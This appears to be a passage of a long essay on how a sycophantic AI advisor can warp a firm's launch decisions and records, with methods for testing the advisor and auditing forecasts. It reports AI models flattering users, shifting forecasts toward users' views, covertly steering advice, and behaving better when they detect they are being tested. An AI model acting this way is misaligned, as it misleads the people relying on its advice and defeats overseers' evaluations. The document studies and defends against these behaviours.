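Suppose the advisor endorses 50 launches and 25 of them miss their targets. The firm then asks the same advisor to classify the results, and it counts ten of the misses as successes because they built the brand. Its endorsements now appear to have been right 70 percent of the time instead of 50. If managers trust it more the following year because of that score, the bias has begun to reinforce itself. Agreeing with the manager both times would be enough to cause this, even if the advisor weren't defending its earlier endorsements.

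AI developers face a version of this measurement problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted in September 2026, estimates that the model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether those models share a blind spot about their own work. The figure could be accurate, too high or too low, and human raters would make errors too. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor such measurements.

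An outside check is limited by what the evaluators can see and publish. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. This estimate doesn't measure the share of research that Claude led, so it doesn't test the 26 percent figure.

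METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other AI developers. The launch firm's task is easier because it can compare an AI model's verdict with units sold.

### How agreeing too soon limits what an organization knows

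All four routes reduce the number of independent views in the firm or make those views harder to use. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a simulation to show why this matters. The simulated world consists of 30 questions, each with two possible answers. Each of 50 people starts out randomly right, wrong or without an opinion on each question. The organization's official set of answers, called the code, starts blank. Neither the people's beliefs nor the code is updated by direct observation of the world.

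In each round, people learn from the code. Wherever a person's belief differs from the code's answer, the person adopts that answer with probability p₁. The code also learns from people, but only from those who currently have more right answers than it does. On a given question, let k be the number of people in this better-informed group who disagree with the code, minus the number who agree. If k is positive, the code switches to the group's majority view with this probability:

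1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ

With p₂ at 0.1 and k at 3, for example, the chance is 27 percent.

The code starts out blank, so almost everyone has more correct answers than it does. It therefore learns from the whole group, whose answers are on average no better than chance, and its first answers are close to guesswork. It improves later, when only some people still have more correct answers than the code and their majority view is more likely to be right.

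That improvement depends on the better-informed people keeping their views long enough for the code to learn from them. If p₁ is 0.9 and the code's answer stays the same, 99 percent of the disagreement with that answer disappears within two rounds, even where the people who disagreed were right. If p₁ is 0.1, 59 percent of the disagreement remains after five rounds. Once everyone agrees with the code, learning stops and any remaining errors become permanent.

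March found that organizations ended up knowing the most when their shared beliefs, which he called the code, were updated quickly from people who were slow to adopt them. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, but fast learners gained the most from it. Individuals therefore have little reason to learn slowly, even though the organization needs some who do.

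Early agreement does more damage if the world changes. March also ran a version in which each correct answer had a 2 percent chance of reversing in every round. An organization whose members all agreed had no way to notice the changes, and its accuracy drifted down to chance. At that rate, an organization that stopped learning with 80 percent of its answers right would have 65 percent right after 17 rounds. Replacing about a tenth of the staff each round prevented this decline. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to be in the code already.

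### Two opposite dangers

An advisor entrenches the differences between managers' views if it confirms each one, and removes them if it gives every manager the same view. Either could harm the launch firm, and March's model helps explain why the harms differ.

If the advisor confirms what each manager already believes, managers will adopt the firm's shared rules more slowly. Based on March's model, this could even help the firm, because unusual views would last longer. A manager who doubts the rule against fourth-quarter launches may be right, and an advisor that supports the doubt gives the firm more time to find out.

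But the benefit depends on the firm knowing whose views to learn from. March's code always learns from better-informed people, and the simulation identifies them automatically. The launch firm has to identify them from their results. If the advisor has helped every manager explain away their misses, the best and worst managers will have similar records. The firm would then have many different views but no good way to choose among them.

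If the advisor gives every manager the same view, it acts like a code that people adopt quickly. A general-purpose model also learns little from this firm, so the managers may converge on what was in the model at the start. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows that ordinary AI advice can make people's choices more similar. Almirall and Tucci cite another experiment, in which writers with access to AI-generated ideas wrote stories that were more creative but also more alike.

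How much variety a shared source removes depends on how people use it. In Almirall and Tucci's simulation, diversity among firms fell by 0.140 on their scale when firms copied the best visible firm, but by only 0.060 when they chose from the shared catalogue after checking what suited them. The two arrangements differed in several ways, so the checking may not explain the whole difference. The simulation concerns firms in an industry, but departments that adapt an advisor's suggestion to their own products might preserve variety in a similar way.

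The same model could create both problems. It might agree with experienced managers, who usually state a view, and give its standard answer to new employees, who often don't have a view. The firm would then keep its old disagreements and lose the fresh views that March's newcomers supply.

### What could keep the effect from building up

Rival groups are one safeguard. If marketing and finance want the same money, each can use the advisor to prepare its case, and the advisor's agreeableness helps both. Finance may raise better objections than it could have written alone. This improves decisions if someone has to hear both sides and later compare their forecasts with the result. Without that comparison, better arguments may only make each side more stubborn.

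A flattering review doesn't change how much a launch sold or how much money is left. If a firm makes 10,000 units and sells 6,000, the other 4,000 are still in the warehouse. Repeated misses eventually use up the cash for new launches, and someone outside the launch team will ask why. This pressure is probably the strongest of the counterforces, because it doesn't require anyone to notice the advisor's bias. However, the firm can't tell from a shortage of cash which lesson was wrong, and in a boom there may be no shortage.

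Competition can also restore variety. March's second model has firms competing for first place. A higher average performance always improves a firm's chances against one rival, but widely varying results matter more when there are many rivals, because the winner will probably be a firm with an exceptionally good result. A firm whose advisor makes its launches more reliable but more alike could therefore do better on average and still lead its market less often. If leading the market matters enough to its managers, they have a reason to try something the advisor wouldn't suggest to everyone.

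Replacing the model might work like staff turnover in March's simulation. A new model may question an explanation that the old one accepted, since it has no earlier endorsements to stay consistent with. The gain will be smaller if the new model leans the same way, as all 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison did, or if it starts by reading the old one's reports. March notes that staff turnover likewise helps less when an organization recruits people who already share its beliefs.

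Users may also learn to discount agreement, especially if they keep count of the failed launches that the advisor endorsed. The three-week experiment shows little sign of this, since users of the affirming model kept finding it more helpful than users of the neutral model found theirs. But those users had no sales figures to check the answers against, while managers do, and can learn from them if they still count missed targets as misses.

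These counterforces act mainly on people's current beliefs and choices. They seem to protect less against a wrong rule in the firm's records. Such a rule can survive new managers, new models and a general suspicion of flattery. If the effect does build up over years, it will probably last longest in the records.

### What each side predicts

If the effect builds up, the firm should look different in its fifth year with the advisor than in its first. If the counterforces are strong enough, most of the change should come soon after the firm adopts the advisor, and the effect should then level off or fade.

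| What to observe | If the effect builds up | If the counterforces win |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' confidence compared with their hit rate | The gap widens each year | The gap levels off or shrinks |
| How often managers consult colleagues | Keeps falling | Stays level, or recovers after costly misses |
| Response to the advisor's endorsements | Stays strong or grows | Weakens as managers gain experience |
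| Effect of removing the advisor | Errors continue | Errors fade within months |

The two dangers should also affect managers' private forecasts for the same launch differently. The forecasts should stay far apart or move further apart if the advisor entrenches each manager's view, and move closer together if it gives everyone the same view. Forecasts also converge as managers learn the truth, so convergence is worrying only if accuracy doesn't improve.

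Some of these patterns would take years to detect. Suppose the gap between confidence and hit rate widens by three percentage points a year. With 60 launches a year, chance typically moves the annual hit rate by six or seven points, so the firm would need about seven years of results to distinguish the trend from chance. The firm could notice much sooner that people were talking to colleagues less or that the range of forecasts was narrowing.

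## How to test whether an advisor agrees too much

The launch firm should test the advisor its managers actually use, with the same instructions, documents and memory. A model that does well on a public benchmark can behave differently once it has information about the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of everyday AI conversations from 38 students, then asked five models for personal advice with and without context from those conversations. A user profile based on the conversations raised agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT 5.1.

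*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on questions about company finances. GPT-5.2 answered 87 percent of one set correctly, and still did so after a user insisted on a wrong answer. Its accuracy fell to 49 percent when the prompt included invented user preferences that pointed to a wrong answer, and to 79 percent when the model retrieved the preferences with a tool. The researchers, who work for the AI company Writer, wrote these preferences to mislead, so an ordinary manager's profile would probably do less harm. But a firm that tested GPT-5.2 only by arguing with it would have missed the effect of user preferences.

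The tester should work in a copy of a real manager's account and start each trial in a new conversation. After each trial, the tester restores the copy's memory to its original state so that one trial can't influence the next.

### Mirrored prompts

The tester chooses 30 real decisions and writes each one up three times with identical facts. In one version the user says "I'm leaning toward launching", in another "I'm leaning against launching", and in the third the user gives no view. The advisor answers in its usual way, and only then does the tester ask for the probability that the launch will hit its target. One launch might produce these made-up results:

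| | User leans for | No view | User leans against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of hitting the target | 68% | 55% | 46% |
| Arguments for launching | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Arguments against launching | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The forecast moves by 22 percentage points between the two leanings, and the share of arguments in favor of launching falls from 75 to 38 percent. The tester needs both measures because one can change without the other. An advisor might recommend a small first order every time but give each manager mostly the arguments that manager wants to hear.

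Some movement toward the user's leaning is normal, since all 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favored it. Their experiment also provides a rough scale. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it, and the difference was 59 points for the model instructed to be more supportive.

Testing an advisor with only one side of a question can make a stable preference look like sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that a small Llama model agreed 90 percent of the time with a user who said books are better than movies. It disagreed about as often with a user who said the opposite, so it had a stable preference for books. The model was sycophantic about cats and dogs, agreeing with whichever the user preferred.

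A stable preference can also be a problem. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions. This test would not detect an advisor that favors every launch, whatever the manager thinks, because its advice would not change.

The wording of a prompt can also change the advice, so the tester should write each prompt in at least two ways and run each version several times. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes research in which changes of pronoun or tone reversed models' moral advice. If the movement in the forecast typically varies by 15 points between decisions, a test of 30 decisions will give the average movement to within about 5 points either way.

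### When moving toward the user is reasonable

A manager's opinion is evidence, so the advisor should sometimes move toward it. *BASIL* separates reasonable updating from sycophancy by asking for the same probability when nobody gives an opinion, when a named third person expects the outcome, and when the user expects it. The opinion should be about equally useful as evidence whoever holds it, so any extra movement toward the user's opinion, compared with the third person's, is suspect.

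Atwell and colleagues measure the extra movement in log odds, which keeps changes near 0 or 100 percent comparable with changes near the middle:

extra movement = ln[p(user) ÷ (1 − p(user))] − ln[p(other) ÷ (1 − p(other))]

Here p(user) is the advisor's probability when the user holds the opinion, and p(other) is its probability when the third person does. Suppose the advisor gives a launch a 70 percent chance of succeeding when nobody has expressed a view, 74 percent when a colleague expects success, and 82 percent when the user does. The colleague's opinion adds 0.20 to the log odds and the user's adds 0.67, and only the difference of 0.47 counts toward sycophancy.

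The method distinguishes models that a simpler test would treat alike. GPT-4o-mini's estimates moved by 0.40 when the user held the opinion, but they also moved by 0.32 when a third person held it. A very small Llama model barely responded to a third person's opinion but moved by 1.16 in response to the user's, enough to turn a 50 percent estimate into 76 percent.

*BASIL* also checks whether the advisor's probabilities fit together. Suppose the advisor gives a launch an even chance, then learns that a retailer has ordered early. It estimates that 60 percent of successful launches get such an order, and 30 percent of unsuccessful ones. By Bayes' rule, its new estimate should be:

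(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 67 percent

If the right answer is 67 percent, an advisor that says 82 because the user is optimistic is 15 points too high. If the advisor instead underreacts to the order and would have said 55, the user's optimism might push it to 65, which is closer to the right answer for no good reason. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy generally increased error when models were overreacting to evidence and reduced it when they were underreacting. A tester who looked only at accuracy could therefore miss sycophancy in a cautious advisor.

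The comparison with a third person can understate sycophancy, because mentioning one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it. It can also overstate sycophancy, because the user may know more than the third person, which would justify more agreement. The launch firm can deal with the second problem by describing both people as having the same experience, for example "the manager who ran our last six launches expects a hit" and "I ran our last six launches and expect a hit".

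With good records, the firm could also estimate how much a manager's opinion should change the advisor's forecast. If managers had privately expected success for 70 percent of the launches that succeeded and 50 percent of those that failed, a manager's optimism should raise the estimated chance of success from 50 to 58 percent. An advisor that raises it to 68 percent is giving the manager's opinion too much weight.

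### Measuring the number and the tone

Raphaël Raux, Sinan Aral, Harang Ju and Rui Zuo are measuring sycophancy in economically important advice, which is closer to the launch firm's problem than advice about personal conflicts is. Cheng and Reshidi cite the team's 2026 working paper, *AI sycophancy and human decision-making*, as a benchmark of leading models. According to *AI Sycophancy: When It's Good, and When It's Not*, an article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the team distinguishes numerical sycophancy, in which an answer moves from the facts toward the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance.

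The team first measures both kinds of sycophancy in current models, then tests how far people's opinions shift when they use models set to different levels of sycophancy, and finally examines whether people make better or worse decisions. The researchers randomly assign participants and ask how confident they were at the start and how much sycophancy they noticed. They suspect that the best level varies, so encouragement might help an unsure new employee but annoy an experienced manager. The article describes the experiment as still in progress and gives no results.

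The launch firm can already score the advisor's forecasts separately from its tone. If the advisor forecasts sales of 10,000 units without knowing the manager's view, and 10,600 after the manager suggests 12,000, its forecast has moved 30 percent of the way toward the manager's figure.

### Plans with a planted error

For the second test, the tester takes 20 sound plans and adds one serious error to a copy of each. The advisor should be able to find the error in the material it has. For example, the plan might count the same retailer's order twice, or claim that a previous launch hit its target when the sales file shows that it missed. The user then asks an ordinary question, such as how to present the plan to the board, without mentioning errors. Ye and colleagues found that only 11 of 70 papers covered silence about a user's mistake.

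The advisor passes a trial only if it names the planted error. General advice to "validate the assumptions" doesn't count. If it names 14 of the 20 errors, its rate is 70 percent, but with so few plans the true rate could plausibly be between 48 and 85 percent.

A missed error may show a lack of ability rather than sycophancy. To find out, the tester submits the same flawed plans again and asks the advisor directly to look for mistakes. Suppose the advisor finds 18 errors this way, but only 11 of those 18, and no others, when the manager sounds enthusiastic and asks about the board. The advisor can find the other seven errors but doesn't mention them in normal use. If the way of asking made no difference, all seven changes would go in the same direction only about once in 64 tests. Some of the difference may come from the change of task, so the tester should also ask the board question in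 a neutral tone.

The 20 original plans are just as important, because an advisor that finds a serious flaw in every plan would score perfectly on the altered copies, even though managers would soon stop listening to it.

### Past decisions with the results hidden

The third test checks whether the advisor endorses good plans more often than bad ones. If it doesn't, its endorsements carry no information about a plan's quality. For each of last year's 60 launches, the tester gives the advisor the manager's original question and the documents that existed on the day of approval, and the advisor says whether the firm should go ahead. Someone who doesn't know how the launch turned out decides whether the answer counts as an endorsement. *BASIL* includes a similar task, in which models read part of a negotiation and forecast how it ends.

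Suppose the results are:

| | Launch hit its target | Launch missed its target |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor endorsed it | 27 | 25 |
| Advisor didn't endorse it | 3 | 5 |

The advisor endorsed 90 percent of the successes and 83 percent of the failures. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.08. After an endorsement, a manager multiplies the odds of success by this ratio, which raises an even chance to only 52 percent.

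With only 60 launches, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.88 to 1.32. An endorsement would lower a 50 percent chance to 47 percent at the bottom of that range and raise it to 57 percent at the top. If endorsements were unrelated to results, the advisor would still do at least this well about 35 percent of the time. The firm would need roughly 400 launches of each kind to reliably detect a difference as small as the one between 90 and 83 percent.

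But sixty launches are enough to recognize a much better advisor. An advisor that endorsed 24 of the successes and 12 of the failures would have a likelihood ratio of 2, with an interval from about 1.25 to 3.2. Its endorsement would raise a 50 percent chance of success to 67 percent.

The advisor's eight objections look more useful, since five of them concerned launches that missed. On these figures, an objection lowers an even chance of success to 38 percent. But the interval for the likelihood ratio behind that estimate runs from 0.16 to 2.3, which includes 1, so the objections could also be worthless.

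A ratio near 1 doesn't prove sycophancy, because the files may not contain enough information for anyone to predict the result. The tester should repeat the test with the manager's opinions removed. If the ratio rises to 2, the manager's optimism was keeping the advisor from using evidence in the files. If it stays near 1, a less agreeable advisor probably wouldn't predict launches any better. The test covers only plans the firm approved, so it can't show how the advisor would handle plans that managers rejected.

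### Who should score the answers

An AI model can score hundreds of answers cheaply, and it does well when the judgment is simple. In So and Imas' experiment on executive bonuses, the scores came from the dollar amounts the models recommended. Two people who read 100 of the answers reached almost identical scores, with correlations of 0.99 and 1.00.

Interpreting an advisor's reasons was harder. For instance, AI judges had to decide whether an answer mentioned the company's long-term value and then dismissed it. Their agreement on such questions ranged from 0.56 to 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some results also became less stable when the researchers reworded or reordered the judges' instructions.

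The launch firm could have a model count the arguments in each answer and have two people score a random 50 answers without knowing which way the user leaned. If the people and the model often disagree, the people should score the rest. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive it, so the firm should also ask a few managers which answers struck them as flattering. If the managers notice the flattery but not the missing arguments, they will probably discount answers that flatter them rather than answers that leave arguments out.

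### Short and long conversations

Single-question tests understate how often some models give in. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave in to users' mistaken medical claims in about 2 to 3 percent of single exchanges and 6 to 9 percent of longer conversations. Invented evidence made them more likely to give in during a single exchange, but less likely in a longer conversation. A short test can therefore also give the wrong idea of what makes an advisor give in.

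The tester should continue some of the mirrored conversations for three more rounds, objecting each time without offering a new fact. In others, the tester should supply a real fact that ought to change the answer. A good advisor keeps its answer when the tester only objects and changes it when given the fact. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes earlier tests that don't distinguish between these two cases.

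The launch firm should also run the mirrored prompts with memory on and off, since an advisor that seems balanced with a new employee may agree much more with someone who has used it for a year. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models given stored memories extracted from earlier chats were sycophantic 2.4 times as often on a science test, and 1.55 times as often on a moral test, as models given the chats themselves.

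### Senior and junior users

The tester should also send the advisor the same prompt twice, once as a vice president and once as an employee in their first month. The launch firm can't assume from So and Imas's results that its advisor will defer to rank, because they varied the model's supervisor rather than the user's seniority and tested mostly small or older models.

Claims of expertise may sway an advisor more in some subjects than in others. Cheng and Reshidi cite research in which models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Launch decisions are probably closer to law, because the advisor can't simply calculate the answer. A vice president may also really know more, so the tester should include a version in which the vice president is someone other than the user.

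### How a test can mislead

The most serious danger in the third test is that the advisor already has information about the result. News about a well-known product may be in its training data, or a file called "lessons from the failed launch" may be on the shared drive. The advisor would then endorse the successes and reject the failures, and its likelihood ratio would look excellent. The tester should prefer launches that finished after the model's training data ends, block access to later files, and clear any memory of the launch. Asking the advisor what happened to each product is a useful check, but even if it answers "I don't know", hints about the result may still affect its advice.

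The advisor may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested, and OpenAI's newest models show more signs of doing this. Tidy prompts with obvious errors make detection more likely. The tester can borrow wording from managers' real messages, including typos, and then score a sample of ordinary conversations in the same way. If the advisor's arguments are much more one-sided in ordinary conversations than in the test, the test result is probably too favorable.

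An advisor can also disagree regardless of the merits. Buchan adjusted a model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, and its agreement on the topics where it had agreed with both sides fell by 89 percent. But it also became 20 percent less likely to agree with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. Similarly, a launch advisor told to be tough might reject every plan. Its verdict would not change between mirrored prompts, and it would catch most planted errors because it criticizes everything. The sound plans in the second test and the successful launches in the third would reveal that it rejects good plans too.

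### When to repeat the tests

A passing result applies only to the version tested. The developer can change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with the update it later withdrew. The tester should record the date, model version, instructions, memory settings and available documents, and save every answer.

The firm should repeat the mirrored prompts and flawed plans whenever any of these things changes, and before a new group of employees starts using the advisor. Running a smaller set each month would catch unannounced changes. Running the tests twice on the same system at the outset shows how much the scores vary by chance, so the firm doesn't mistake that variation for a change in the model.

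Some of the prompts should be new each time, because the advisor may have stored the old ones or the firm may have adjusted the advisor's instructions to suit them. The firm can rerun the past decisions after a major change, but it will have 60 new results only once a year. It can combine several years of launches to narrow the interval if it runs every launch through the current version of the advisor.

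## How to record decisions and test the record for false learning

Tests of the advisor show how it answers, but the launch firm also needs to know how those answers affect its managers' judgment. Managers can't reliably report this from memory, so they have to write down their expectations both before and after taking advice, while the result is still unknown.

### What goes in the record

An entry can fit on one page. This made-up example is for a launch with a target of 10,000 units in its first six months.

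| Field | Example entry | What the firm can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and confidence before consulting the advisor | 65% chance of selling 10,000 units by June 30 | How good the manager's own judgment is |
| Forecast and confidence afterward | 80% | Whether advice improves forecasts or only raises confidence |
| Rejected alternative | Pilot in two regions first; rejected because it would cost three months | Whether the firm keeps turning down the same option, and why |
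| Result that would count as failure | Fewer than 10,000 units by June 30 | Whether anyone moved the target later |
| Saved conversation | Full transcript, model version and attached files | What the advisor said, and what the manager told it first |
| Date of review | July 15 | Whether the review took place on time |

The firm might keep the chat locked until the manager has entered a forecast, because one made after the chat can't serve as the "before" figure. The manager should also leave the forecast out of the chat, because sharing it would give an agreeable advisor a number to agree with. Nobody should be able to edit an entry later, although people can add dated notes.

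A forecast also has to be about something that will clearly either happen or not by a set date, because nobody can score a forecast like "this should do well".

The failure line works better if the manager adds outside events that would excuse a miss, such as a strike at the main retailer, and events that would make a hit mostly luck, such as a competitor running out of stock. Managers can still bring up an event they didn't foresee, but they should have to give evidence that it affected sales. Recording the rejected alternative helps in a similar way, because reviewers can see that the launch may have missed because there was no pilot. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, conclude that encouraging people to consider other causes of an outcome can reduce their sense that they knew it all along.

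### Why memory isn't good enough

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past outcome as more predictable than it was. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein, 2016) describes an early demonstration by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, who asked people to forecast the events of President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union. After the trip, people who had thought a meeting with Chairman Mao unlikely remembered thinking it likely.

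Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, found that telling people how a historical event ended made them rate that ending as more likely, even when the report was false. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two later failures.

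Studies in which people had to remember their own expectations are more relevant to the launch firm. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people did a task and then recalled how confident they had been beforehand. They remembered their confidence as closer to their actual performance than it had been, by about a third of a standard deviation. Training that targeted people's awareness of their own thinking didn't significantly reduce the error, which is a reason to prefer a written record to a warning about bias.

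The closest business evidence comes from people trying to start companies. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, followed 198 founders who later gave up. While still trying, the founders put their chance of success at 77.3 percent on average. After quitting, they remembered it as 58.8 percent. Individual memories were off by an average of 30 points in either direction, and the correlation between the original and remembered figures was only 0.15. The earlier question asked whether the business would be operating in five years, and the later one asked whether it would become an operating business at all. Lasting five years is harder, so the wording probably doesn't explain the drop.

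These founders had lost most of the evidence that they had been too optimistic, and 86 percent thought their next startup would have a better chance. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats this kind of error as a form of overconfidence, because people who remember the past as unsurprising underestimate how much they have to learn.

People misremember results too. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) studied about 230 managers of food and beverage stores who competed for bonuses every quarter and received detailed feedback each time. The managers tried to recall a ranking they had received about two months earlier and predicted their next one. The best performers remembered their rankings accurately, while the others made substantial errors, mostly in their own favor. Managers with more flattering memories also made more overconfident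 predictions. Measured against forecasts based on their past rankings, 48 percent of managers were overconfident and 21 percent were underconfident. Overconfidence persisted even among managers with long experience.

A manager who remembers the forecast as lower than it was, and the sales as higher, will see little shortfall to explain. Looking up the facts seems to help. *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (Walters and Fernbach, 2021) reports that 411 investors recalled an average return of 44.1 percent on their most consequential investment of the year, when their statements showed 39.8 percent. In a later experiment with 366 investors, those who looked up their consequential trades were less overconfident and less inclined to trade often than those who recalled them from memory. The launch firm should therefore show managers their own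 past results whenever they enter a new forecast. *Investor Memory* (Gödker, Jiao and Smeets, 2024) found that people over-remember the gains on assets they chose themselves and then reinvest too much in them, and managers usually choose their own launches.

Huffman and colleagues found that overconfident store managers performed no worse than the others, so an auditor who finds overconfidence should report it as a fault in judgment and check separately whether it reduced sales.

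Asking people in a review whether they could have seen the result coming can't replace the record. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations shifted toward the outcome, but they also rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. Someone can therefore misremember a forecast and still sincerely say that the result surprised them.

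Judging a past event as if its outcome were unknown may have a lasting effect on hindsight bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* compared people who had finished a session by judging an event this way with people who had finished by judging it in hindsight. Two weeks later, when everyone tried to ignore the outcome, the first group gave it a probability of 54 percent and the second 63 percent.

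### Companies that already check their forecasts

Many large companies carry out post-completion audits, comparing what a capital investment achieved with what its sponsors predicted. Huikku (2009), in *Post-Completion Auditing of Capital Investments and Organizational Learning*, interviewed managers at the 30 largest Finnish manufacturers. Sixteen ran these audits systematically, four occasionally and ten not at all. The companies valued the audits mainly for planning future investments, since an audit usually comes too late to rescue the investment being audited. But several filed the reports badly or made them hard to get at, so planners of new projects couldn't easily use them. The evidence for the benefits is managers' opinions, and Huikku didn't measure whether later investments did better.

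The people who propose a project usually audit it too. In *The construction of persuasiveness of self-assessment based post-completion auditing reports*, Huikku and Lukka examined 22 audit reports at a large European forestry company. Each mill drafted the report on its own investment. One manager at headquarters said that without outside control such a report "will be their self-portrait". The company therefore had business-area and group staff challenge each draft. Steering groups had also followed the projects from the start, which made large problems hard to hide.

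Huikku and Lukka also cite a laboratory experiment in which managers with more responsibility for a project were less willing to share unfavorable private information about it. Managers were also less willing to share it when the audit was meant to judge them than when it was meant for learning. The launch firm should therefore keep the record's forecasts out of bonus decisions and have someone outside the launch team enter the sales figures.

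The forestry company audited investments about a year after completion, when most of their income still lay ahead. Staff combined the first year's actual figures with new forecasts for the remaining years, and the summary for senior management labeled the total "actual". The launch firm could make the same mistake. If a product sells 3,000 units in three months and its manager forecasts 7,000 for the next three, early reviewers can report that the launch is on target. The review date should fall after the sales period ends, and reviewers should never add a forecast to a result.

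*Post‐completion audits* reports a study that found no significant relationship between adopting such audits and how much companies invested. This is only partly reassuring for any managers who fear that a permanent record will make people too timid to propose anything, because total spending could hold up even if people proposed safer projects.

### Confidence before and after the advice

Suppose the firm's managers are 65 percent confident that each launch will hit its target before they consult the advisor, and 80 percent confident afterward. Suppose also that half of the 60 launches hit their targets. The gap between confidence and hit rate then doubles, from 15 points before the consultation to 30 after it.

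The Brier score measures how far forecasts were from what happened. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each launch, the auditor counts a hit as 1 and a miss as 0, subtracts the result from the forecast, and squares the difference. The score is the average over all launches:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

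| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Score on each hit | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Score on each miss | (0.65 − 0)² = 0.42 | (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| Average, with half of each | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The managers gained a little on the hits and lost much more on the misses. Both scores are worse than a manager would get by ignoring the plans and always saying 50 percent.

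Because the score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, managers can expect the best score when they report what they believe. A manager who believes a launch has a 60 percent chance of success and says so can expect a score of 0.24. If the same manager says 90 percent to impress the committee, the expected score is 0.33, which is worse.

The firm needs the Brier score as well as the gap, because advice can widen the gap and still be useful. Suppose that after consulting the advisor, managers had said 80 percent for every launch that went on to hit and 55 percent for every launch that missed. Their average confidence would have been 67.5 percent, so the gap would have grown from 15 points to 17.5. But the Brier score would have improved from 0.27 to 0.17, because the advice helped them tell good launches from bad ones.

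Luck is unlikely to explain why the scores worsened in the original example. The 80 percent forecasts would have scored better than the 65 percent forecasts only if at least 44 of the 60 launches had hit their targets, but only 30 did. A recession could have caused many launches to miss at once, though, so the auditor should check whether one event explains a large share of the misses.

Without a record, errors of memory could have hidden the whole problem. Suppose the firm had instead asked managers at the end of the year how confident they had been after the advice. If they correctly remembered 80 percent for the hits but misremembered it as 60 percent for the misses, an error about as large as the founders', their score would have been 0.20, which is better than a coin toss, when they had actually done much worse than one.

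### Three things to count each year

The auditor first counts how often advice changed a decision by comparing what the manager intended before the chat with what the firm did. Changes of price, date or order size count. The record must also include plans that managers dropped, or the firm will overlook cases where the advisor talked someone out of a bad launch. If advice raised confidence in 55 of 60 cases and changed two decisions, managers were mostly getting reassurance. The plans may have been good, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the advisor, but if half the launches missed, there was probably something to change. Even if advice changed none of the 60 decisions, the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent.

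The firm can also check the direction of the changes by seeing whether managers who start with high and low sales forecasts move closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary AI advice had this effect on people with opposite leanings.

Next, the auditor compares how often reviews attribute misses and hits to outside causes. Suppose they do so for 18 of 30 misses and 6 of 30 hits. If reviewers treated both alike, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 200 such records. The difference is hard to justify at a firm that hits half its targets. It is easier to justify at a firm that hits nine in ten, because a miss there is unusual and may well have an unusual cause.

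Leaders excused their failures long before AI, so the imbalance alone doesn't show that the advisor is at fault. The auditor has to compare reviews managers wrote with the advisor's help to those they wrote without it, which takes far more data.

The last count is how often someone changed a target after seeing the result. The auditor compares the failure line in each entry with the measure the review used. Suppose nine reviews used a different measure, and eight of the changes turned a miss into a hit while one did the reverse, raising the reported hit rate from 50 to 62 percent. If changes were equally likely to go either way, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in 25. This count is the easiest of the three to act on because the firm can restore the original targets and recalculate the hit rate the same day.

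### Adding the advisor to Zollo's tests

Zollo's two tests for a confidence trap ask whether managers who think more highly of their past results do worse on the next decision, and whether this gets stronger with experience. The launch firm can add a third question, whether AI use makes either pattern worse. It would estimate this equation across all its launches:

R = α + β₁S + β₂E + β₃(S × E) + β₄A + β₅(S × A) + β₆(E × A) + β₇(S × E × A) + controls + ε

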